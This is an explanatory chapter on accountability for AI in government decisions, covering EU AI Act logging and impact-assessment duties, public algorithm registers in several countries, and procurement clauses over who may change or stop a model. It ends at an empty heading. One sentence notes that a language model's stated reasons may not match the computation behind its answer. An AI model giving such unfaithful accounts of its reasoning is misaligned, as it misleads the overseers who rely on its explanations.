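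Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period, and financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for their own sector. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the agency may have no logs under its control.

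Six months may be too short a time to keep logs if a claimant appeals. Suppose the model puts a claim on hold on 13 April 2028, the agency refuses it on 13 July, and the claimant has three months to appeal. If she appeals in the last week and gets a hearing in December, the agency may already have deleted the log on 13 October. A "period appropriate to the intended purpose" should arguably last until the final appeal is over, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

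In July, the European Union postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 along with the other high-risk duties, but did not change their wording. The amended Act also calls for the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26. Technical standards should eventually give vendors more detail on all the high-risk requirements, but the Commission acknowledges that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. Until then, an agency can start with the vendor's instructions, which must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

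### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 comes closer to an authority record. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance must do the same. The Article does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants.

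As Eduverse reproduces it, the assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if those risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints

In the last two items, an agency would explain who can release a claim, hear an appeal or stop the model. But Article 27 requires only a description of the arrangements, not the holder, limits or start date of each power. An agency could write "trained reviewers oversee all holds" without mentioning that they can't release claims above €500. If it attached its authority record instead, the supervisory authority that receives the assessment could see the limit.

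The deployer must update the assessment if it considers any of the listed information has changed. Lowering a cut-off by five points might qualify, since it affects more people, but the Article leaves that judgement to the deployer. The July amendment also lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where it already contains the required information. This saves work, but that assessment may omit who can change the cut-off, since a data protection officer may have had no reason to ask. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire for the assessment, and including a field for the holder of each power would add very little work for deployers.

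### What 100 practitioners recorded

Chappidi and colleagues studied how record-keeping changes the work it describes. They asked 400 workers with software development experience about their jobs, then invited those who had used or managed algorithmic systems to take the full survey until they had 100 responses. Respondents came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts. Many worked in commerce, finance or professional services.

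| What respondents reported | Respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It still records some information by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
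| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23% |
| An outside organisation queried or challenged the records | 11% |

Automatic records covered information such as customers, usage, performance and finances. People most often mentioned recording the system's design and updates by hand, which suggests that the history of a cut-off may depend on someone remembering to write it down. None of the published categories is specifically about who may make decisions or stop the system, although "organisational information" could include it.

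Only 15% thought their organisation failed to record something it should. This is weak evidence that the records are complete, because people who have never thought of recording who chose a cut-off won't notice when it's missing.

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful with customers' details. Others reported staff who became "depressed and less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Several said that resistance had faded with time, though not completely. The survey can't establish how common evasion is, because respondents were partly describing their colleagues and people who evade records successfully are unlikely to be noticed.

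Chappidi and colleagues explain these reactions with a theory by Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. He called this capture. Someone studies the work, divides it into units that a computer can represent, and gets staff to work in those units. Staff then adjust to the tracking, and managers analyse the results and revise the system. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture" when institutions do it to be accountable.

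Their main example is office attendance. Some employers recorded when staff badged into the building, and some staff responded by badging in for a coffee and going home. Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours, so it also had to track when people left.

The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose reviewers must choose a reason from a menu of "income mismatch", "missing document" and "identity unclear". A reviewer who confirms a hold because she has no time to read the file would still have to choose one of the three. After a year, the agency would have statistics on income mismatches but no evidence that its reviewers were overworked.

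### What the records cost

**Staff surveillance.** A record of how long Moser had the file open can show that the agency gives its reviewers too little time, but her manager could also use it to discipline her for being slow. Reviewers who expect to be disciplined may leave files open while they do something else, and the record would then no longer show how long reviews take. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring workers. The agency could give managers times by team and allow access to individual times only for an appeal or a formal investigation. It would then be slower to notice one careless reviewer, but re-examining a sample of files is a better way to find her than timing her.

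**Privacy.** A decision record can contain a claimant's income, her score and an official's suspicions about her. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can do harm if they leak, and that police or surveillance agencies may take an interest in them. Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But deletion can prevent scrutiny. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face-recognition system deleted images of people it hadn't matched. This protected their privacy but made it harder to test whether the system was fair.

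The agency could keep full records for held claims until the last possible appeal, then remove names and keep the scores, outcomes and model versions for testing. It should also log who opens the records, so that an employee can't look up a neighbour's claim without leaving a trace.

Detailed logs can be expensive to store, and Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes. That cost is a weak objection to keeping records at the benefits agency. If each of its 100,000 annual claims had a 10-kilobyte text record, a year's records would take up about one gigabyte. Old versions of the model, which the agency would need to recalculate a disputed score, might take up more.

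Recording a reason for each of 5,000 holds a year would take reviewers about 83 hours at one minute each, but 500 hours at six minutes each. In 500 hours they could study 1,000 files for half an hour each, and a claimant is better off if the reviewer spends the time reading her payslips.

### Reasons written at the time and reasons written later

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* argues that an explanation must be a record of the reasoning as it occurred, rather than a summary written afterwards. It says several sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, require this. That overstates Article 12 of the Act, which requires logs of events and doesn't mention reasoning.

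The practical argument for recording reasons at the time of the decision is stronger. If Moser writes her reason in April, she doesn't yet know whether the claimant will appeal. By September she may know that the payslips proved the claimant right, and even if she is honest, she may remember more doubt or more care than she had. In the Pintarich case, the tax official's note was persuasive partly because he wrote it before anyone disputed the letter.

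Reasons written at the time can still be unreliable. A reviewer who expects an investigator to read her file may write "All available evidence considered" to protect herself, whether or not she considered any. The specimen record therefore also shows which documents the reviewer opened. Her statement about the tax record is accurate, but she didn't open the payslips, so she didn't check the most obvious explanation for the mismatch. If reviewers also had to enter a provisional view before seeing the score, the agency could compare it with their final action to see how often the score changed their minds.

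Even when a language model writes its reasons at the time of the decision, they may not match the computation that led to its answer.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* uses a hash chain to guard against later changes. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody edits Moser's reason in September, the code for her entry changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This would expose staff who altered records before an audit and changed them back afterwards, provided the system logged every edit as a new entry. A person who controlled the whole chain could recalculate every later code, so the agency should send the latest code to an outside body every evening. The chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it.

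Later explanations are still useful. Moser may remember that a software fault kept the payslips from opening that morning, which her original reason doesn't mention. The agency should let her add this in September as a separate, dated entry and leave her April entry unchanged.

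## What public registers reveal about decision authority

The invented agency's authority record names Ruth Adler as the person who can stop its scoring model, but a claimant may never see that record. Outsiders depend on what an institution publishes. For AI in government, this may be an entry in a public register, which lists the systems that public bodies use, with set fields for each. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024, an international count had found 69 active repositories.

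Many governments that use AI still have no list of its uses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one. The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will be listed in a non-public section.

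Four fields could help a reader find out who holds authority over a system. But an institution can fill in all four truthfully and still reveal very little, as two possible entries for the invented agency's model show.

| Field | An informative entry | An uninformative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Benefits Agency; the director of operations may stop the model | Benefits Agency |
| Human involvement | Reviewers may release claims up to €500 a month, and team leaders may release larger ones | Trained staff oversee all decisions |
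| Legal basis | Benefits Act, s. 12; Delegations 14 to 16 | Relevant legislation |
| Appeal route | Appeals office, which may pay arrears but can't change the cut-off | Usual procedures apply |

Even the informative entry wouldn't show that Ines Laval had lowered the cut-off without authority. A register describes only the system, so a reader has to look elsewhere for what staff did.

### A benefits tool in the UK register

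The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives public trust and the sharing of innovation as reasons to be open about these tools. Central government bodies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect or interacts directly with the public, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. The government only recommends publishing records for the rest of the public sector.

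The Department for Work and Pensions published a register entry titled *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* on 10 February 2025. Employment and Support Allowance is a benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. Applicants describe their condition in their own words, and a language model finds the closest match on the department's list of recognised conditions. An automated system registers the claim with that match. A caseworker, whom the department calls an agent, then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

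The entry lists a deputy director in the department's Strategic Delivery Unit as the senior responsible owner. It names Accenture as the supplier and says that Accenture staff did most of the development under DWP project managers. It doesn't state whether the deputy director can switch the tool off, or who would have to approve a new model.

DWP gives inconsistent accounts of who decides. In the field on how the tool fits into the process, it first states that the tool "does not make a decision", then describes eligibility as a decision "being made at the point by the system", with the agent overseeing. In other fields, it says that the agent decides, and a spokesperson told The Independent that caseworkers always make award decisions. The inconsistency is probably due to bad drafting, but it matters because people in the UK have additional rights when a significant decision is made without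 meaningful human involvement.

Agents must approve the suggested match or correct it if it is wrong. DWP lists as a risk that this review might not be meaningful. It says it has trained staff not to simply accept the result, and that checking the match is one of the tasks shown on their screen. The entry doesn't include how often agents change the match. In DWP's test on 360 cases, the model got 13% wrong, or about 47. If that rate held in use and agents corrected only 2% of matches, they would be missing most of the errors.

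According to the entry, matching has also saved an estimated 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases since July 2020, or a little over three minutes per case. Much of that saving came before the language model replaced a cruder tool in 2024. DWP expects agents to spend less time on the medical condition and still notice when the match is wrong, but the entry doesn't show whether they do both.

One field gives a monthly average accuracy of 91.4%, which DWP describes as "constantly analysed and reviewed". According to another field, staff had yet to carry out a planned check on a sample of live matches, because operations seemed content with the tool's accuracy. These could both be true if, for example, DWP calculates the monthly figure from agents' corrections, in which case every mistake an agent missed would count as a correct match.

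DWP's register entry links to the normal appeals process, which DWP says applies because an agent makes the decision. DWP doesn't tell applicants whether the person hearing the appeal will see the original description of their condition beside the match. The entry has no field for the legal basis.

### Comparing registers across 72 countries

Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries, along with some for the EU as a whole and for the world. They describe their sources as 17 instruments, but their results suggest 16. They found 17 national sources, excluded three, and added two international collections, which makes 16. They also compared 120 pairs of instruments, the number of pairs 16 instruments would produce (16 × 15 ÷ 2).

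Das and Guha compared the registers by grouping similar questions into 23 common fields. Every register included a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and 14 included a description. Far fewer had fields that would help a person challenge a decision. Only France and the Netherlands had a field for legal basis, and by Das and Guha's count only the US inventory had one for appeals.

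Das and Guha's count of appeal fields appears to be wrong about the UK. The DWP entry has an appeals field, which the original UK specification, *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, marks as required. Das and Guha may have used only the fields visitors can search by in the UK's *Algorithmic transparency records*, such as organisation, function and phase, which don't include appeals or human review. They don't confirm this, but it would also explain why they found the UK records almost 100% complete. Appeal fields still look rare, but the apparent mistake is a reason to check the other national results before relying on them.

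Distinguishing between two kinds of missing information is more useful than any single count. A **structural omission** means the register never asks for the information, while a **reporting omission** means it asks but the agency leaves the field blank.

Suppose two countries each publish register entries for 500 AI systems. The first country's form has no appeal field, so none of its entries mentions appeals, even if every agency has an appeals office. A campaigner who wants that information has to persuade whoever designed the form to add the field. The second country's form has the field, and agencies have filled it in for 150 systems. There, the campaigner can ask the agencies responsible for the other 350 why they left it blank.

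A register field may be blank for a harmless reason. For example, a weather model needs no appeal route, but a fraud model probably does, and an empty field looks the same for both. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 European registers which recommends that public bodies explain why information is missing instead of leaving the field empty.

Completion rates can mislead readers who ignore how many fields each register includes. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies filled in an average of 54.9% of them. Argentina's register had only five, all complete. If every field applied to every system, an average US record would contain 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. But Das and Guha report that US agencies often left the appeal process field blank, so an affected person may still learn little from the broadest register about where to appeal.

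The comparison also combines different kinds of authority. Das and Guha put "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" into one field, though they kept the original wording in their data. They needed broad categories to compare so many registers. But a register can have this field without showing whether staff must approve an output or may only override it.

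A register may also be incomplete. Das and Guha compared the UK register, which then had 133 records, with an EU-run collection that had 135 for the UK, and could confirm only six systems that appeared in both. They may have missed some matches because the two sources used different names or counted systems differently, but a person who searched only one list would probably have missed many systems in the other.

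### Canada's register and the border agency's name matching

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) classifies every entry using a framework called ADMAPS. The framework covers what the algorithm does, including its data and uncertainty; the bureaucracy around it, including training and law; and the discretion left to staff, including their expertise and rules of thumb.

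One researcher coded the entries first, then refined the codes with the other three and settled disagreements in discussion. They didn't measure how often coders working separately would agree, citing research guidelines that support leaving this out. Their counts are therefore more reliable than their interpretations, such as the judgement that some entries play down uncertainty.

About 86.3% of the systems were for government employees. Many were chatbots, translation tools or legal research aids, where the lack of an appeal route hardly matters. When a system affects the public, trained staff generally make the decision, according to the entries. For example, a security screening tool flags areas of concern, and officers make the final decision. But the entries rarely include details of how staff learn to interpret an output, what they must do with it, or how they would recognise a mistake.

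The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 searches several datasets for names that resemble a given name, ranks the matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review its flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is advice, a trigger for mandatory screening or an informal shortcut.

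Suppose the tool flags a traveller because her name resembles one on a watchlist. If the flag is advice, the officer may look at her passport and let her through. If a rule requires him to send every flagged traveller for a second inspection, whoever set the threshold for a match has already decided that she will be delayed. Even without a rule, he might send her because his colleagues always send flagged travellers. In all three cases, the agency could truthfully write that an officer makes the final decision.

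Das and colleagues studied the register entries and didn't observe anyone using the systems. The border agency may have a detailed manual that tells officers what to do with a match. Their study shows that the public can't learn this from the register, which is a weaker finding than showing that officers follow the tool without thinking.

Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a widely criticized tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications. They couldn't find it in the register under that name, though it may be described under another. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish impact assessments, which should provide a second public source. But Das and colleagues cite an earlier count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

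### Empty fields in Germany

Germany has no national register that public bodies must use. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. They marked each item as met, partly met, unmet or impossible to check from outside.

The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), or marketplace of AI possibilities, is by its own description the federal administration's central transparency register. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 that were planned, decommissioned or at a stage in between. It has fields for a data protection impact assessment, but they were empty for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed, and no agency had explained why. Fields on human oversight and on reducing harm were also incomplete. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, has no comparable fields for data protection assessments,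 which in Das and Guha's terms is a structural omission rather than a reporting omission like MaKI's.

The second platform's poor result is less serious because the platform exists mainly to promote research and industry projects. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist also gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Their evidence about MaKI is stronger because that platform has the relevant fields and its stated purpose is transparency.

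Neither platform lets a reader comment on a particular entry, so someone who spots a mistake has only a general feedback form. Listing systems is voluntary, and Peljto and colleagues found none listed by the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports of AI use in German law enforcement. A reader can't tell whether those forces have no systems to list or have chosen to leave theirs out.

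### What Australians can find without a public register

Australia's library of government AI uses is open only to members, so Das and Guha excluded it from their comparison. Anyone else has to search agencies' websites. In its 2025 review, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) tested what a member of the public could find this way, and found that only four of 23 agencies disclosed automated decisions.

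For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, OAIC staff identified 64 statutes that authorise automated decisions. They then searched the agencies' websites, publication plans and AI transparency statements, without asking the agencies directly. If an agency disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence, such as news articles or independent reviews.

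An agency may have authority to automate decisions and never use it, which limits what we can conclude from the figures. Of the ten agencies that didn't mention automated decisions, OAIC found outside evidence of such decisions at one, which used a program to calculate fees. The other nine may have had nothing to disclose. OAIC's summary counts two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it, but its detailed results show outside evidence for three.

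Some agencies published information about authority. The Department of Veterans' Affairs listed the laws that let it automate decisions, and the health department identified the delegated person who authorises automation. Another agency described who was delegated to make decisions and mentioned a policy on automation, but the OAIC couldn't find the policy on the agency's website. None of the four agencies that disclosed automated decision-making clearly explained how they used it.

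The OAIC recommended that agencies publish the statute that authorises them to automate decisions, whether they use that authority, and a list of the decisions involved. Under Australia's Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule or practice that it should have published, if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. A claimant might be able to use this against an automated rule, but would first have to discover that the rule existed.

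### Appearance of accountability or first step

Critics argue that registers can make governments look accountable without giving anyone more control. Cath and Jansen, whose work Peljto and colleagues review, found that Amsterdam and Helsinki had registered mostly uncontentious systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They called the result "ethics theater". The body that uses a system usually writes the entry itself, and nobody has to verify it. Das and colleagues see registers as a starting point for public scrutiny and fear that it will stop there.

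The British campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that the public is learning less than it used to. Its report *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* examines three large DWP programmes and gives examples of information that the department once disclosed and now withholds. The group wants to halt some of these uses of algorithms, so it isn't neutral, but others can check its claim by comparing older and newer disclosures. The medical matching tool was DWP's first entry in the UK register, according to The Independent, although the government had already made entries mandatory.

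Others regard an incomplete register as a reasonable start. UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* quotes Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who welcomed a new set of UK records as evidence of the government's commitment but said there was "a long way to go" before the public would trust it.

The DWP entry supports her view. Before DWP published it, an outsider might not have known that a model matched medical conditions. Now a journalist can ask how often agents correct a match, how DWP calculated 91.4%, and whether the deputy director can switch the tool off. The entry's contradictions are useful too, because DWP would have to explain which of its statements is right.

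Registers may also improve decisions before anyone outside reads them. In a Dutch study that Peljto and colleagues discuss, Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But the watchdogs and oversight bodies she consulted said the published information was of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

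The case for registers as a first step is convincing where somebody has to answer follow-up questions. As Bovens argued, publishing information doesn't guarantee that a forum will examine it. An institution may also refuse to disclose more than its entry contains. In a case before the Information Commissioner's Office, the Department for Work and Pensions cited government guidance that entries generally needn't include anything a department could withhold under access-to-information law. A journalist who asks for a detail missing from an entry may therefore be refused under the same exemption that kept it out.

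None of these studies measured how often a register entry led an outsider to ask a question, get an answer and change a decision, so the benefit to outsiders is plausible but mostly untested. The Dutch evidence for a benefit inside government is somewhat better.

Governments could make the entries more useful at little cost. Das and Guha suggest a short set of common fields, plus others for matters such as human involvement and appeals. It would also help to record which office can stop the system and when someone last changed a threshold. If the invented agency's entry gave 9 February 2026 as that date, a claimant whose payment stopped in March would know to ask who had approved the change.

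## How procurement contracts divide authority between buyer and vendor

At the invented agency, someone had to accept the vendor's update before the cut-off could drop to 75. If the contract had let the vendor lower it alone, Daniel Roth would have lost authority over the cut-off when the agency signed, regardless of what was written in the authority record.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because agencies often sign a vendor's standard terms, and a clause that lets the vendor modify its service at any time looks like ordinary small print.

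### Five powers that a purchase can move

| Power | How the vendor can end up with it | Clause that keeps or shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | The terms let the vendor update the service whenever it likes | Notice of each change, the agency's written approval, and a right to return to the old version |
| Setting defaults | The software arrives with its settings already filled in | Only the agency may choose or change the listed settings |
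| Limiting permitted uses | The contract adopts the vendor's usage policy, including later versions | The policy as it stood at signing applies, and new limits need the agency's agreement |
| Holding the logs | The model runs on the vendor's servers | The agency owns the logs and receives a copy every day |
| Ending the service | The vendor may withdraw the product at short notice | A minimum notice period, with service continuing during the handover |

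A vendor should have some of these powers. If it finds a security hole on a Sunday, it shouldn't have to wait until Monday for a manager. It may also know better than the agency which uses don't suit its model.

Default settings are the easiest to lose control of, because nobody at the agency sees anything change. Suppose the software arrives with a cut-off of 80 and a rule that claims stay on hold until a reviewer releases them. If the agency switches it on without changing either setting, the vendor has in effect chosen both. The agency could require a manager to type each value into a handover form and sign it, which would take perhaps an hour.

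### Clauses for the cut-off

Suppose the agency renegotiates its contract before the next update. A right to 30 days' notice would give it time to object, but helps little if the contract treats silence as consent and the vendor emails someone who is on leave. The agency should insist on written approval. Requiring "the customer's approval" is too vague, because anyone with a login might seem able to give it. Under a clause requiring a signature from an office that the authority record lists as able to approve updates, Ines Laval's acceptance in February wouldn't have counted, and the vendor would have had a reason to check before installing the update.

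A clause that protects only the cut-off of 80 would be easy to get around, even by accident. If a retrained model gives every claim five more points, a cut-off of 80 holds the same claims that a cut-off of 75 did before. The agency should therefore define a change by its effect. The vendor could run last year's 100,000 claims through the new version and seek approval if the result changes for more than 50 of them. The vendor should count every changed result, not just the total number of holds, because a new version could hold the same 5,000 claims a year in total but place 1,000 of those holds on different people.

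To allow rollback, the vendor would keep the previous version ready and restore it within one working day of a request from the director of operations. Without this clause, an agency that receives a faulty update may have to choose between using it and scoring no claims. Rollback doesn't release claims already on hold, so the vendor should also list every claim that the withdrawn version scored.

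A contract that gives an agency access to logs should require the vendor to deliver a copy every day. If the agency only had a right to request the logs, it would have to rely on the vendor for evidence in a dispute between them.

The contract should also require the vendor to help with appeals, for example by identifying within ten working days which records raised a score. When the model confused a claimant with another woman, this requirement would have shown the appeal officer the other woman's tax record. At two hours each, 500 appeals a year would take 1,000 hours of the vendor's time. It is better to agree on a price for that work before signing than to find out during an appeal that the vendor owes no help.

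An exit clause applies when either side leaves the contract. The vendor might have to give 12 months' notice, keep the model running during the handover, and deliver past scores and the history of settings in a format that other software can read. If the vendor does not hand over the history of settings, the agency can no longer show who lowered the cut-off or when.

### What the main instruments cover

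*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which issued the document as memorandum M-25-22. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common products that include some AI, such as word processors. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) still listed the memorandum in July 2026.

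M-25-22 is strongest on testing. Contracts must let the agency regularly evaluate a system using the agency's own test data, which the vendor can't see, and vendors must provide the access and time to do so. Contracts must also permanently prohibit vendors from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.

The memorandum is weaker on changes to a system. Vought only encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards and be rolled back if they fail, and tells agencies to "consider" requiring notice of new AI features. An agency could probably comply with the memorandum and still sign a contract that let the vendor lower a cut-off without warning. Even such a rollback clause might not help, because lowering the cut-off from 80 to 75 would catch more fraud and could pass a performance standard that measured only how much fraud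 the system caught.

Contracts cover the power to override or stop a system indirectly. They must ensure compliance with M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI, which, according to the National Law Review, include human intervention, appeals and pausing systems that don't comply. But they don't have to state who can order an override or a stop. M-25-22 advises agencies to set criteria, where practicable, for ending the use of a system, and these could trigger a stop.

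A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires contracts for large language models to address compliance with those principles. Agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which is a much smaller power than overriding those outputs.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI come closer to an authority clause. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised them in March 2025. Buyers can choose to attach the full version to contracts for high-risk systems and the light version to contracts for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to build a system that people can override and interrupt, in line with the EU AI Act, and to help explain individual results. But the buyer still has to decide which employee may stop the system. The clauses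 also leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer who adopts all of them can still have poor remedies.

IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, guides public buyers of AI through defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Buyers could bring up who has the power to stop a system at several of these steps, but they have to negotiate a clause on it themselves.

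The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, offers an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as the system's purpose, data, performance and governance (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure or Marketing?*). The coalition also offers a legal addendum, the Vendor Agreement, which *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes as a ready-made set of contract requirements. Under the agreement, vendors must plan for and remedy AI incidents and give governments a way to monitor and audit performance.

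| Instrument | What it is | Who may override or stop |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Binding instructions to US federal agencies | Covered only through M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI |
| EU model clauses, full version | Optional schedule to a contract | The supplier must make both possible, and the buyer chooses the people |
| IEEE 3119 | Optional buying procedure | Depends on the contract that the buyer negotiates |
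| AI FactSheet | A vendor's answers about its technology and practices | A vendor may describe human review, but its answers give nobody a power |

None of the four gives a complete list of who holds each power. An agency could fill this gap by attaching its authority record to the contract. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes something similar for systems that cities use in public spaces, with contract clauses on decision boundaries, audit access, updates and the end of use.

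### Purchases that never reach a negotiation

Model clauses help only when a buyer and a vendor negotiate. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI without negotiating. Five of the seven couldn't develop AI themselves, so they depended on vendors.

In a formal purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, staff score the bids, and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner. The interviews revealed several ways around this process:

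- An employee buys a cheap tool with a government purchasing card, or signs up for a free one, and accepts the vendor's terms as they stand.
- A company, foundation or university donates a system. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift".
- A city "piggybacks" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating it.
- A vendor adds AI to software that the city already uses.

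Cities set spending limits so that the most expensive purchases get the most scrutiny. This works reasonably well for purchases like school buses, but price is a poor guide to how much authority a tool will have. A free tool that ranks job applicants can affect more people than an expensive one that drafts minutes. An IT leader in one city said his department could see little of what other departments bought below the limit. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including gifts, because even gifts came with contracts.

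Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that cities acquire most AI through these other routes, but they didn't count purchases. They found participants through professional contacts and referrals, which skewed the sample towards large cities. The evidence that the routes exist is stronger, because the researchers checked the spending limits in the cities' procurement handbooks.

Three cities had responded by adding a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process. The review can catch free tools, as long as employees know they have to ask for it.

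### Why cities had little leverage

Negotiating didn't guarantee good terms either. Employees described vendors that refused to reveal how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Some vendors wouldn't let cities turn off new AI features. One contract limited a city to five support calls.

Cities also generally had to sign contracts before they could use a system, and once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had accepted. M-25-22 partly addresses this problem by directing federal agencies to test products before choosing a vendor, as far as practicable.

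Cities could sometimes stop using a vendor's product. One stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. This is much harder when the AI is part of software that every department needs, and six of the interviewees described trouble disabling such features.

City employees' leverage over a vendor depended partly on whether they could block the purchase, because a vendor has little reason to answer a reviewer who can't. One IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, worked under a policy that made an AI review a condition of purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she refused to buy the system. In other cities, reviewers couldn't block a purchase, and the cities went ahead with systems that failed to meet their standards.

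After the purchase, somebody has to check that the system works. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor neither supplied evaluations nor explained how to do them, so staff created their own measures. Seven interviewees thought vendors should do this work. Johnson and colleagues disagree because companies may be unwilling to report bad results and public employees are better placed to represent residents. Their argument about incentives is sound, but a city without an analyst can't do the evaluations itself.

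### What vendors disclose about themselves

The FactSheet is meant to help buyers who don't know what to ask. In an April 2026 study, Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from the public sector. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 the highest. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 FactSheets contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. (The study gives the number with the lowest score for evaluation as 21 in one place and 22 in another.) No vendor reported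 a test on publicly available data.

Even an accuracy figure can be uninformative. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. If 3% of the invented agency's claims were fraudulent, a model that never flagged a claim would be 97% accurate.

Vendors had reasons to give vague answers. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so some companies treated the form as an advertisement. Others feared that competitors would read it or get it through a public records request. Many build on larger companies' models, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data went into them. The coalition mainly checked whether FactSheets were complete, not whether the answers were accurate.

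Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify quality based on FactSheets alone, and that governments use them to start a conversation. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which could have made them lenient, but their findings are unflattering to it. The sample is small compared with the hundreds of vendors they say have used the form, and it includes only companies that chose to submit one, so vendors that refuse may be even less open.

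A vendor's vague answer can still be useful if the buyer follows it up. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask whose employees do the reviewing, whether they can change a result, and what happens when they have no time. It should then put the answers in the contract, because it may have no remedy if the vendor later abandons a practice mentioned only on a form.

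### The Defense Department and Anthropic

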